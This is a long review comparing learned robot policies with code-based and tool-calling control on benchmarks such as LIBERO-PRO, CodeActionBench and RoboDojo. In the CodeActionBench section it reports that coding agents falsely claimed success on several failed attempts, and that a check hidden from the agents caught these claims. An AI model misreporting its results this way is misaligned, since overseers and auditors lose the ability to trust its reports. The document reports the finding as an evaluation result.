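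The training data include things that developers would usually throw away. Besides good demonstrations, Ai and colleagues used failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work, videos of people doing tasks, and web data. A network that simply imitated all of this would learn to fail as well as to succeed. They therefore labelled the robot recordings with:

- the length of the attempt, which indicates speed
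- a quality score from 1 to 5
- whether the robot made a mistake in that segment

These labels become part of the prompt. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast speed for the task. It also specifies whether the commands should be joint angles or gripper positions. Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the laundry recordings, with and without labels. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but could decline when they left the labels out.

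The software can also strengthen the effect of a label. It calculates the motion with and without the label, then pushes the result further in the direction of the difference. Ai and colleagues use this technique, called classifier-free guidance, to improve performance on tasks that need dexterity.

**Pictures of the goal.** Words can leave out details that matter for a motion, such as how to grip the handle of a fridge door. π0.7 can therefore also receive subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see once the robot has made progress on the subtask. A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these images from the current camera images and the subtask. It makes new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. This takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end chips, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile.

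### Results for π0.7

Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Across 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in sequence, it followed considerably more instructions than the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6. It also roughly matched specialist versions of π0.6, each trained on one task by trial and error, at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

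π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of large industrial arms for which its training data contained no laundry folding. Using subgoal images, it succeeded 80% of the time, with a progress score of 85.6%. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, made three attempts each by remote control. Ai and colleagues report an 80.6% success rate and a 90.9% progress score for them. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives exactly 80.6%, so the rate or the number of counted trials must be slightly off.) The result shows that the skill transferred to a new robot body. Because the operators had no practice, it does not show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person who has practised with these arms.

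π0.7 could also do some longer tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, if a person talked it through each step. Ai and colleagues then used those spoken steps to train a second model that gives the instructions automatically.

Success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot always tell what is new, because a dataset this large may contain a similar motion under another label. Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, on its own robots.

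### What a reviewer can inspect in the mug task

If a robot running π0 or π0.7 tries to put the mug on the plate while keeping the gripper away from the laptop, its operators can log:

- the camera images and joint angles that went into the network
- the instruction, plus any subtask, labels and subgoal images
- the motion values in each chunk, and which of them the robot executed
- the exact version of the model and the random noise that each chunk started from

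This log is most useful for replay. Given the same inputs, model and noise, the software should reproduce the same motion values, apart from tiny numerical differences. The noise is easy to forget, but without it a rerun could take the mug round the other side of the laptop, and an investigator might conclude that the log was wrong.

**Checking against a rule** is possible for only one chunk of motion at a time, which lasts one second at 50 commands per second. The 15 cm check also needs the laptop's position, which the VLA does not output, so the engineers have to add a separate vision function. Even with that function, rejecting a chunk may leave the arm stuck at the edge of the zone, because the next camera images will look almost the same and the network may propose almost the same motion.

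A reviewer has little to read before the robot moves. π0 provides only one second of motion values. π0.7 adds the subtask in words and perhaps a picture of the goal. This is a real improvement, because anyone can look at a picture of a mug on a plate and see whether the gripper is close to the laptop. But the picture shows where the motion should lead, not the path to get there. The robot doesn't wait for approval, and its motion can differ from either the picture or the words.

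The log helps least with finding the part at fault, because a VLA has no separate vision function or planner to test. If the gripper hits the laptop, an investigator can still rerun the last chunk before the collision with the same noise but without the words about the laptop. If the motion values stay the same, the words had no effect at that moment. The investigator could then edit the laptop out of the image and run the network again. If that changes nothing either, the laptop did not affect the motion, but it remains unclear whether the network failed to recognise it or recognised it but did not avoid it.

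### An instruction the network may not follow

In the mug program, `plan_path` uses the 15 cm margin to calculate which positions are allowed. In π0, the instruction "keep the gripper away from the laptop" is part of o in the formula v(A(τ), o), along with the camera images and joint angles. The instruction can change the motion, but nothing in the network requires it to. The training loss measures only how closely the output matches the demonstrations, not the gripper's distance from a laptop. The instruction will therefore have the right effect only if training has connected words like these with motions that keep the gripper away from an object.

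RT-2's robot data gave it little chance to learn to keep away from an object. The instructions described skills such as picking up an object, opening a drawer or moving one object near another, but none involved avoiding something. RT-2 would have to get the meaning of "keep away" from web text and apply it to the path of the arm. It is hard to predict what RT-2 would do, because a detour round a laptop is partly a relation between objects and partly a motion, and web training gave RT-2 no new motions.

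More varied data helps, but Ai and colleagues describe a problem that remains. If the robot always did the same thing in a certain scene during training, the model will often repeat that action there regardless of the instruction. They tested π0.7 on two tasks that reversed what the recordings showed, putting rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, and moving food from a microwave to a fridge. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both, although it needed subgoal images to do well on the microwave task. In the mug task, if the recordings always show the arm going straight from mug to plate, the arm may well do the same with a laptop in the way, whatever the instruction says.

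Classifier-free guidance works with any part of the prompt, so it could in principle strengthen the effect of the words about the laptop. But it would only push the motion further from what it would have been without those words, and it still wouldn't set a minimum distance for the gripper to keep from the laptop.

Developers can test how often a VLA follows such an instruction, but testing can't guarantee that it always will. If the gripper stays 15 cm away in all of 100 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to desks, laptops and wordings like those in the test.

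## What tests show about code and learned actions

The tests that compare generated code with VLAs have far fewer than 3,000 trials. Most have between 10 and 100 per task, which is enough to show large differences but not to certify either design. In Google's 2025 tests, learned motion did better on tasks that need dexterity. In tests from 2026, code appeared to do better when the robot had to do something its training did not cover, but that result is less certain than it first looked.

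### Both designs in one laboratory

In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind describes two models built on Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that handles text and images. One, also called Gemini Robotics, is a VLA. The other, Gemini Robotics-ER, has extra training in "embodied reasoning", such as pointing to the handle of a mug or judging where a gripper should close. It outputs text, so it can control a robot by writing code. (Google has since released Gemini Robotics 1.5, which puts a planner above a VLA.)

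In the code tests, Gemini Robotics-ER controlled a two-armed robot by writing code that called a few functions. These moved a gripper to a given pose, opened or closed it, and read the robot's state. The model itself found objects and proposed grasps from above. After each piece of code ran, it could also look at new images and write more code, which the original Code as Policies could not do.

In simulation, this succeeded in an average of 53% of trials across seven tasks, with 50 trials per task. It succeeded in 86% of trials at lifting a banana and 72% at putting a mug on a plate, but 0% at putting a toy in a box and closing the lid. Gemini 2.0 Flash, without the extra training, averaged only 27% with the same functions. Better scene understanding therefore roughly doubled the code's success rate, although neither model had learned from robot motions.

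On the real robot, Gemini Robotics-ER averaged a 25% success rate across three tasks. It passed a banana from one gripper to the other in 3 of 10 trials, wiped a surface in 4 of 9, and folded a dress in none of 9. The team attributes the drop in banana handovers, from 54% in simulation to 30%, to imperfect calibration and other real-world noise. It attributes the dress failures mostly to imprecise grasps.

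The team also tried a method between code and a VLA. It put ten demonstrations into the model's prompt as text, listing the positions of objects and the poses of the grippers. The model then wrote a similar series of gripper poses for the new scene, without any retraining. The reported average was 65% both in simulation and on the real robot, including 5 successes in 9 attempts at folding the dress. (The three real-world rates actually average 64%.)

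The demonstrations helped most when the details of the motion mattered, as in handing over a banana or packing the toy. But success at putting the mug on the plate hardly changed, at 74%, and success at putting a bowl on a rack fell from 60% to 36%.

### Why code struggles with cloth

A program needs a position for each thing it handles. To get one, the model picks a point in the camera image, and the software converts that point into robot coordinates using the camera's calibration. A one-centimetre error may not matter when picking up a banana, but it can make the gripper miss the edge of a sleeve.

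Cloth also changes shape when the gripper pulls it. A program could locate the corner of a sleeve again after each movement, but someone would have to decide which parts of the dress to track and how the arms should respond to each new shape. A demonstration contains much of this information without anyone writing it down. This is probably why the same model went from no successes to five when it had examples to copy.

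Controlling force is a related problem. Fu and colleagues, whose CaP-X tests are discussed next, call generated code brittle for inserting parts and pouring, which need continuous correction based on camera images. A program can include a feedback loop, but the model has to specify the right measurements and corrections, and the vision functions have to run quickly enough.

The Gemini Robotics VLA learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations collected over 12 months. The team tested it on 20 tasks from this dataset without further training on any single task. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of the tasks and was particularly good with flexible objects, such as cloth and a headphone wire. Some of the most delicate tasks, including inserting a shoelace, remained difficult.

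These results are not directly comparable with the 25% for code. The VLA's 20 tasks came from its training data and differed from the three real tasks in the code tests. Gemini Robotics-ER wrote code without any demonstrations. The results are good evidence that demonstrations help with cloth and other dexterous work, but they do not show how a VLA would do on an unfamiliar task, or how code would do with better functions.

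### How much the primitives do

Fu and colleagues asked how much of generated code's success comes from the model and how much from the people who wrote its primitives. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Each model had 100 trials per task at each level of difficulty. For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote and debugged programs with the same functions, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

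The four main levels give the model progressively less help:

| Level | What the program can use |
|---|---|
| S1 | Large primitives and exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | Large primitives and positions estimated from camera images |
| S3 | Small primitives, with examples of how to call them |
| S4 | Small primitives, with descriptions but no examples |

At S2, a program can request a cube's position and a suitable grasp, then move the gripper there. At S3 and S4, it has to find the cube's outline in the image, use depth measurements to turn its pixels into points in space, and convert those points from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. It then has to choose a grasp and calculate the joint angles. A mistake at any step can send the gripper to the wrong place.

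Average success fell with each level from S1 to S4. Fu and colleagues found that crashes at the lower levels explained only part of the decline, because other programs ran normally and still failed. No model matched the human-written programs at S4, although the comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers could debug their programs and the models had one attempt.

Small primitives therefore let a reviewer read more about the motion, but in longer code that is more likely to be wrong.

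Models succeeded more often when they could read error messages and printed values, then write more code. Adding camera images directly gave worse results than text alone. Having a separate vision-language model describe what had changed in the scene worked better. Fu and colleagues suspect that the images hurt because models rarely train on code and pictures of physical tasks together. All 12 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so this may no longer be true of the best models.

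Fu and colleagues used these findings to build CaP-Agent0, which works with small primitives. It gets a written description of the scene after each step, generates several candidate programs at once and merges them into one. It has a library of nine helper functions, which Gemini 3 Pro extracted from earlier successful programs. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, partly because it could look at the scene again and retry.

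The retries were also useful in two simulated household tasks, where a wheeled robot had to find and pick up an object. CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for the human-written program, which often lost sight of the radio when the robot got too close. Both picked up a soda can 72% of the time.

A reviewer could read and test the nine helper functions once and then recognise them in later programs. But the rest of the code is new each time, and the merging step makes it harder to trace why the final program looks as it does.

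### Training a model to write better robot code

Models can also learn to write better robot code through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In an experiment called CaP-RL, Fu and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small code-writing model, rewarding it when its programs completed a simulated task.

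After training, the model's success at stacking one cube on another with a real arm rose from 12% to 76%, or from 3 to 19 of 25 trials. A human-written program succeeded in 21. Success at lifting a cube rose from 24% to 84%. The model had trained only in simulation, using exact object positions, but its programs worked on the real arm because they called the same functions in both settings.

Two of the published programs show what the model learned. Before training, it wrote a program that moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it, without picking up the red cube. After training, its program found a grasp for the red cube, closed the gripper, and calculated the release height from the sizes of both cubes. Anyone who knows some Python can see the difference, whereas the same improvement in a VLA would be spread across millions or billions of parameters.

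Still, the result covers two simple tasks on the real arm, and both used large primitives. It shows some evidence that practice can fix missing steps and poor geometry in a program, but little about cloth, where the available functions may be unable to produce the right motion.

### Moved objects and changed tasks

The best-known comparison between CaP-Agent0 and VLAs uses LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the simulated benchmark LIBERO. LIBERO has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and recent VLAs often succeed more than 90% of the time on its standard tests. But the objects start in almost the same places every time, so a VLA can do well by repeating a familiar motion. LIBERO-PRO tests for this by changing one thing at a time.

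Fu and colleagues used two of these changes on 30 tasks. In one, objects swap places. In the other, the robot has to handle a different object, such as putting a frying pan on the stove instead of the moka pot shown in the demonstrations. The rates below are averages for each of three groups of tasks.

| Change and task group | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moved objects: Object | 17% | 22% |
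| Moved objects: Goal | 38% | 26% |
| Moved objects: Spatial | 20% | 12% |
| Changed task: Object | 1% | 18% |
| Changed task: Goal | 0% | 17% |
| Changed task: Spatial | 1% | 14% |

OpenVLA and π0 scored zero in all six tests. When objects were moved, π0.5 did slightly better than CaP-Agent0, with average success rates of 25% and 20%. When tasks were changed, CaP-Agent0 did much better, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it copes better with new instructions. But all of these rates are too low for either design to be of much practical use.

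The scores near zero may also be partly due to a testing error. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that a model's score on the changed tasks depends on which instruction the test software sends. If the software sends the original instruction, a VLA that correctly moves the moka pot will fail because the test expects the frying pan. In an independent re-test that used the changed instructions, π0.5 averaged 26%, compared with 1% on the public leaderboard.

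The figures that Fu and colleagues give for π0.5 closely match the leaderboard, so they probably have the same problem. The 26% covers four groups of tasks instead of three, so it is not an exact replacement, but it is higher than any of CaP-Agent0's scores on changed tasks. LIBERO-PRO can no longer support the claim that code has a large advantage unless someone repeats the comparison with the correct instructions.

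### Newer VLAs on LIBERO-PRO

Fu and colleagues did not test any VLA newer than π0.5, which came out in 2025. Some later models still do poorly. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) introduces a VLA that succeeded 18% of the time with moved objects and 21% with changed tasks. In the same comparison, X-VLA succeeded 2% and 16% of the time.

RageVLA does much better. Singh and Kanjilal report that it averages 55% across the moved-object and changed-task tests with only 0.21 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as π0. They generated about 133,000 training examples by moving and rotating the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations, changing the surroundings and rewording the instructions. They used a simulator to check that the robot still completed the task in each one.

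Singh and Kanjilal also changed what the action network receives. A separate vision network lists objects and their positions, and the action network gets this list along with information from the cameras. To test whether the action network used the list, they shuffled the positions while leaving the images unchanged. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the network was using the positions.

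Like the answer from `find_object`, and unlike π0's output, the list gives an investigator a position to check. It does not show the path the arm will take, but a learned policy can produce this readable intermediate step and still perform well.

RageVLA's results come from its developers, who trained it once and tested it only in simulation, with the same kinds of objects it had trained on. A company cannot rearrange recordings from a real kitchen as easily as simulated ones. Code has improved too. Singh and Kanjilal mention that ASPIRE, a coding-agent system, also has high reported success on these tests. ASPIRE writes and debugs a program for each task, which is a different kind of preparation from training one policy.

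Other benchmarks show that a VLA's robustness depends heavily on what changes, so a claim that a VLA is or isn't robust means little unless it specifies the changes tested. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites a success rate of 85.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, which also alters LIBERO's scenes. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), X-VLA's success on a single group of tasks ranges from 0% to 100% across 22 types of change.

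Changes to the robot itself can also make VLAs fail. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), nine VLAs succeed on 93% to 98% of standard LIBERO episodes. When the cameras, calibration or timing change by the largest amount in the test, the pooled success rate for eight of them falls to 51%. Moving the camera lowers the rate most. Bad calibration would also cause errors in code that converts image points into robot coordinates, but an engineer can correct the stored camera position without retraining a network.

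### Rewording an instruction and choosing another target

*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing an instruction's wording without changing the task. The instructions for six tasks were shortened, for example from "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" to "put the butter in the basket".

When the instructions were reworded, the success rate of VLA-0, a VLA trained on the original instructions, fell from 97.3% to 75.0%. Most of the loss came from two objects, with success falling from 96% to 0% for butter and from 96% to 50% for barbecue sauce. The system that rewrites its code during the task succeeded only 40.0% of the time with either wording, even though the simulator told it where the objects were. Naouali and colleagues call the comparison only indicative because each reworded task had just 10 trials.

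Other VLAs handle reworded instructions fairly well. In the LIBERO-PRO tests with new wording, the model from *HABILIS Brain 0* succeeded 93% of the time and X-VLA 83%. Both do much worse when asked for a different object, probably because they then have to depart from a motion they learned in the same scene.

*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a VLA chooses the right object when the instruction identifies it by position, as in "reach the second tool from the left". The test used 469 simulated episodes covering 14 household tasks. The scenes were new, and the instructions reversed the spatial relation used in training.

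The basic VLA scored 41.6%, apparently on a lenient measure that also gives credit if the robot was clearly heading for the right object. It used π0.5's architecture with a different vision-language model, and its action network learned from scratch on the benchmark's demonstrations. A VLA with far more robot data might do better, although training first on one public robot dataset helped only a little.

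A second test kept a familiar scene but asked the VLA for a different object from the one in the demonstration. Its score fell to 16.1%, then rose to 38.0% when Chen and colleagues marked the correct object in the camera image. Recognising the object was only part of the problem, since the VLA still failed most of the time in scenes it had trained on. This fits the tendency Ai and colleagues described in π0.7, whose developers found that a familiar scene can outweigh the instruction.

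### What the newest coding agents can do

*CodeActionBench* removes much of the help that earlier systems had. Its agents get ordinary camera images, the cameras' calibration and feedback from the robot, but no depth camera, separate object detector or ready-made grasps. To locate a mug, an agent might choose a point on it, mark that point in two images taken from different positions, and call a function that calculates where the lines of sight meet.

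The benchmark has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including stacking bowls, opening a laptop and hanging a mug on a rack. Nine combinations of models and agent software each attempted every task three times. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate and solved 22 tasks at least once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came second at 49.3%, and the best model from any other company reached 20.0%.

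Astra's 73.3% is an impressive advance for coding agents, since the model had no demonstrations of these tasks and no specialised vision functions. But every attempt at a task used the same starting scene, so the benchmark does not measure how well the agents cope with moved objects. It also included no VLA, so the result does not show that coding agents beat learned policies.

Weaker agents mostly failed before touching anything. Of 491 failed attempts across all nine systems, 280 had no confirmed arrival at the right place. Another 77 got there but had no confirmed control of the object, and 122 either did not finish a step or later undid it. Twelve of Astra's 20 failures came at these later stages. As the models get better at finding objects, a larger share of failures comes from making contact and keeping hold.

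An agent's own report of whether it succeeded is unreliable. Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Opus 5 did so in 13 of its 38. The benchmark detected these false claims with a separate check hidden from the agent. Someone auditing a real robot would need a similar check.

Another gap is that the motion planner checks for collisions between the robot's own parts but not for collisions with the table or the objects on it. In the mug task, the planner could return a path that goes through the laptop. The agent would have to calculate how to keep the arm clear, and a reviewer reading the code could easily miss that the planner doesn't do this.

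### Which design suits which task

The evidence is strongest for cloth and weakest for changed tasks.

| Task property | Current evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and cloth | Learned motion does better | The real-world tests used different tasks |
| Same task, new wording | Code is more consistent; VLAs can still succeed more often | Few trials for some comparisons |
| Different target in a familiar scene | VLAs often repeat the old motion; whether code does better is unclear | LIBERO-PRO's software may have sent π0.5 the old instructions |
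| Moved objects | CaP-Agent0 and π0.5 were close; a newer VLA did much better | Training on rearranged scenes, all in simulation |
| Fast reactions | VLAs do better than agents that rewrite code | A finished program avoids the model's delay |
| Little robot data | Code has a clear advantage | Its functions may need training or expert work |

**Speed** differs by orders of magnitude between the two approaches. The Gemini Robotics VLA takes about 250 milliseconds to turn an observation into a chunk of actions and sends the robot 50 commands per second. It does this with a large network in the cloud and a smaller one on the robot. In tests by Naouali and colleagues, the model took a median of 18.8 seconds each time it rewrote the code. Astra's median attempt on CodeActionBench lasted almost eight minutes, while most of the benchmark's prepared solutions needed less than a minute of robot motion.

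These delays matter less in the benchmark than they would in a home. CodeActionBench does not count a model's thinking time towards the limit on simulated time, so a mug will not roll off the table while the agent writes its next program, as it might with a real robot.

People can approve a finished program before the robot runs it. In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues let a model revise its code over ten practice episodes per task, using outcomes from the simulator, and then fixed the program for the test. But such a program can recover only from failures that it already has code for. When the system in *VLCP* could rewrite its code, it later lifted the object in 15 of 55 episodes with a failed grasp. Its write-once version could not revise the code after a miss. A developer may therefore have to choose between a program that people can approve in advance and one that can correct its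 own mistakes.

Code has its clearest advantage in **data**. Gemini Robotics-ER and the agents in CodeActionBench needed no demonstrations of their tasks, while the Gemini Robotics VLA needed a year of data collection. Once a VLA has that general training, however, it can learn a new task from much less data. The Gemini Robotics VLA learned some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations.

Simulation can further reduce the cost of training data. RageVLA's training set is about 20 times as large as LIBERO's original set of 6,500 human demonstrations. Simulation works when the simulator can reproduce the task accurately and check the result, which is easier for a box on a table than for a crumpled dress.

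A count of demonstrations leaves out the work engineers do to write and test the primitives that generated code calls. Once those primitives exist, code makes most sense for an unusual job that the robot may do only once. If a robot will fold laundry all day, a company can justify recording hundreds of hours of demonstrations, and the tests so far suggest that a model trained on them will do better than code.

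## Frontier models that choose each motion and use code as tools

In 2026 several research groups tried controlling robots with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that had no robot training. The model looks at the scene and makes one tool call, which is a request to run a named function with stated arguments. After the robot carries out the call, the model looks at the result and chooses the next call. The functions are still code that people can read, but the model chooses their order step by step instead of following a complete program.

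### Three places for the decisions

The mug program's code contains all the decisions, so the arm continues to the plate even if the mug has slipped.

A model that makes decisions between tool calls might start by calling a pick-and-place function with one point on the mug and one on the plate. The function performs the whole motion, from approach to release, without further input from the model. If the mug slips, the model can detect this in the next image and call the function again, perhaps with a point nearer the handle.

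The model can also choose every small movement. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, had an ordinary vision-language model write each movement as a line of ten numbers. The first indicates whether the task is finished. The next four give a direction and a distance, the four after that give an axis and an angle, and the last sets the gripper's opening. The distances and angles are in centimetres and degrees, so they don't need converting as RT-2's bin numbers did. Software draws the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's picture and gives the model the distance to the nearest surface ahead.

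Without any demonstrations, this method grasped a cucumber in 93% of trials and folded a towel in 33%. On each of six simple tasks, it beat π0.5 trained on 10 demonstrations per task, but π0.5 trained on 50 matched or beat it. The method generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg.

### How URAI divides the work

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared all three arrangements in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*. They were testing their own system, the Universal Robot-Agent Interface (URAI), and most of them, including both corresponding authors, work at the company Hexafuture.

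URAI uses two models. Before the test, a programming agent, usually Claude Fable 5.1, writes and revises the robot's tools with guidance from a person. During the task, an execution agent uses the tools but cannot read or change their code. The 13 reusable tools include ones for picking and placing, pouring, sweeping and pressing buttons.

Ge and colleagues write the policy as π with two subscripts, θ and φ, where

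φ = (L, C, P)

θ stands for the model's weights, L for the list of tools, C for their code, and P for the instructions on using them. URAI improves only by changing φ, and everything in φ is text that a reviewer can read. The weights stay the same, and nobody can read those.

For each call, the execution agent requests a camera image, picks one or more pixels in it and names a tool. URAI uses depth measurements to convert the pixels into positions. The tool plans every stage of the motion before the arm moves. If a stage is impossible, the tool rejects the call and reports which stage it was. The agent can request a dry run, which returns the plan without moving anything. After a motion, the tool reports which stages it completed. Earlier images then become invalid, so the agent must request a new one before its next call.

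### Results on five RoboDojo tasks

Ge and colleagues tested URAI on five simulated tasks from the *RoboDojo* (2026) benchmark: pouring liquid into a cup, pouring balls into a vase, folding clothes, stacking three blocks, and swapping two blocks. Each of four models attempted every task five times with URAI and five times with direct control, in which the model sends the robot's fingertips to one position at a time. Overall, 53% of attempts succeeded with URAI and 18% with direct control.

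The table gives each model's success rate over 25 attempts and its average time per attempt, including failures. The test of programs written in advance covered only two models.

| Model | Direct control | Program written in advance | URAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32%, 17.4 min | 24%, 15.1 min | 60%, 13.4 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16%, 13.8 min | 24%, 7.0 min | 52%, 9.4 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16%, 25.0 min | not tested | 52%, 17.4 min |
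| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8%, 21.4 min | not tested | 48%, 20.2 min |

Much of the gain came from swapping blocks, where URAI succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and direct control in none. This task requires pressing a button after every move, and URAI's tools for it combine placing a block on a mat with pressing the button. Without this task, the success rates were 42.5% for URAI and 22.5% for direct control. URAI also got extra help with the balls, because the programming agent wrote a special pouring tool after a first round of attempts and Ge and colleagues then ran URAI's attempts again.

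Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, succeeding in 15 of 25 attempts (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 77%). Simate-beta, the best learned policy on RoboDojo's leaderboard, averaged 58.1% on the same five tasks under the benchmark's official protocol. This evidence is not enough to rank the two, and without the block-swapping task the learned policy leads by 63% to 55%.

Another reason not to compare them too closely is that Ge and colleagues repaired a simulator fault that they report made the block-swapping task impossible to complete. But Simate-beta has a 38.7% success rate on that task, so the fault cannot have affected every run on the leaderboard.

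General models seem to cope better with rearranged scenes. Ge and colleagues cite leaderboard figures showing that VLAs, and related policies that also predict how the scene will change, keep a median of 12% to 16% of their success rate when the layout is random. GPT-6 Astra, using a set of tools called RoboProbe, keeps 87%, but its success rate is fairly low, averaging 34.4% on the five tasks above.

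URAI's tools can do more than the models achieve with them. A person who used the same tools, choosing the points by clicking on the image, succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. At folding clothes, a person succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts and the models in 3 of 20. When Astra and Opus 5.5 failed at this task, they had usually chosen the very tip of the sleeve for the first pinch, and the robot's fingers closed on nothing.

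### Deciding before the task or between calls

To separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the decisions, Ge and colleagues had Astra and Opus 5.5 write a complete program using the same tools. While writing it, the models could look at the scene, measure depths and do dry runs, but not move the robot. The finished program could take new measurements and respond to each tool's output, but it ran without the model.

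These programs succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts (24%). The same two models had also averaged 24% with direct control, so using the tools this way brought them no overall gain. When the models could see the result of each call before choosing the next, they succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts (56%).

The comparison puts programs at a disadvantage, though, because unlike those in Code as Policies, these could not call any other model and so had no easy way to recognise a block or a sleeve in a new image. They might have done better with a function like `find_object`.

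The work between motion calls is also slow. Opus 5.5 averaged only 3.5 motion calls per attempt with URAI, but an attempt took more than 13 minutes, and the robot was moving for 37% of that time. The rest went to taking and measuring images and to the model's own work.

### GPT-6 Astra on real arms

Ge and colleagues also tested URAI on two real AgileX arms, with Astra as the execution agent. It put hot dogs on plates in 10 of 10 trials and folded a shirt in 8 of 10. In the first three trials of each task, the hot dogs took an average of about 8 minutes and the shirt about 4.

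For three other tasks, they compared URAI with earlier tests of Astra by other groups. In GPT-Policy, the model chooses one motion at a time and can use videos or robot demonstrations in its prompt. Ge and colleagues report that it unscrewed a bottle cap in 3 of 3 trials, taking an average of 17.9 minutes, and lost none of its 3 games of tic-tac-toe against a person, at 13.6 minutes per game. URAI had the same success on both tasks, taking 5.1 minutes for the bottle cap and 5.0 minutes for tic-tac-toe.

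Robocurve, the start-up that released Inspect Robots, tested Astra on YAM arms with direct control. Ge and colleagues report that Astra placed a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, taking 2.5 minutes on average. URAI succeeded in 3 of 3 trials and took about one minute. Robocurve had limited its arm to 25% of full speed, while URAI ran at normal speed, so the tools may not account for all of the difference in time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that all of these comparisons involve different robots.

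Nineteen successes in 20 is still impressive for a model without robot training, at least on a simple task. Robocurve makes a similar claim about Claude Fable 5 in its company profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. It says the model could do simple tasks with YAM arms and sometimes outperformed openly available VLAs, but that the full results will come later.

### Writing new code during the task

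*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Agent as Policy, that gives the model more freedom. The robot's interface offers seven basic commands, such as taking pictures, moving the gripper to a pose and opening it, but no ready-made pick-and-place tool. The model writes any other code it needs during the task.

In one run, Astra had to fit a pin into a tube with about 0.7 mm of clearance on each side. It wrote a program that found a flat surface on the pin in a depth image, estimated where the tip was and calculated where the gripper should go. Its next command used those coordinates, rounded to a tenth of a millimetre. The arm did not quite reach the target, so the model adjusted the position and continued.

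With Astra, the system succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations, each tested 5 or 10 times. The tasks included assembling parts, turning dice to a chosen number and throwing an object at a target. The system did worst at folding both ends of a towel at once, succeeding in 3 of 5 trials. Folding one end after the other worked every time, but took an average of 51 minutes and cost $24 in model fees.

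A faster version groups several steps into one request and stops if a measurement fails or a motion goes wrong. On a task with four pairs of parts, this cut the average time of successful trials from 37 minutes to less than 8, and the cost from about $17 to $4.

Jia and colleagues also compared their system with ASPIRE, whose finished programs they froze before the test. Both systems used Astra.

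| Task on the real robot | ASPIRE's frozen program | Agent as Policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two pairs of parts | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Four pairs of parts | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pyramid of blocks | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

ASPIRE's programs succeeded in at least 20 of 25 simulated trials on each task but lost most of that reliability on the real arm. When a frozen program did work, it was faster than Agent as Policy, assembling two pairs in 2.9 minutes compared with 9.2, and it needed no further model fees.

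As in the URAI study, a model that could look and decide again did much better than a fixed program. But Jia and colleagues had to adapt ASPIRE to their robot themselves, and the fixed programs in ACE-CaP-0 did far better on real arms than the ones in this study.

### Anthropic's tests at different levels of control

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's success depends on how it controls the robot. The study, done for Anthropic, covered 12 models, including the company's own, mostly on simulated robots. Depending on the test, a model could command the motors or gripper directly, write a controller in Python, train a new policy, or steer one that was already trained.

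When controlling an arm directly, no model completed more than 5.5% of the LIBERO tasks, and several completed none. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best. Berman and colleagues then added a small red cross to the gripper camera's image as a cursor. The model could move it to a point and look up which object was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

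Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, although they contain much of the same information. The model apparently benefited more from querying one exact point than from receiving fuller information about the scene. Letting the models supervise a VLA also brought large gains over direct control.

Direct control is much harder for legged robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that a walking robot needs about 83 commands per second, while a model without extended reasoning produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they paused the simulation while the model worked. Even then, no model got a humanoid up from the floor. Several models could write a Python controller that kept a four-legged robot balanced for almost two seconds, because the controller made the fast corrections.

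Claude Opus 4.6 was controlling a real four-legged robot when it detected a small bin ahead. Its written reasoning was that the bin was out of the way because it was to the left of a cross marking the centre of the picture. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. The written reasoning made the mistake easy to identify afterwards.

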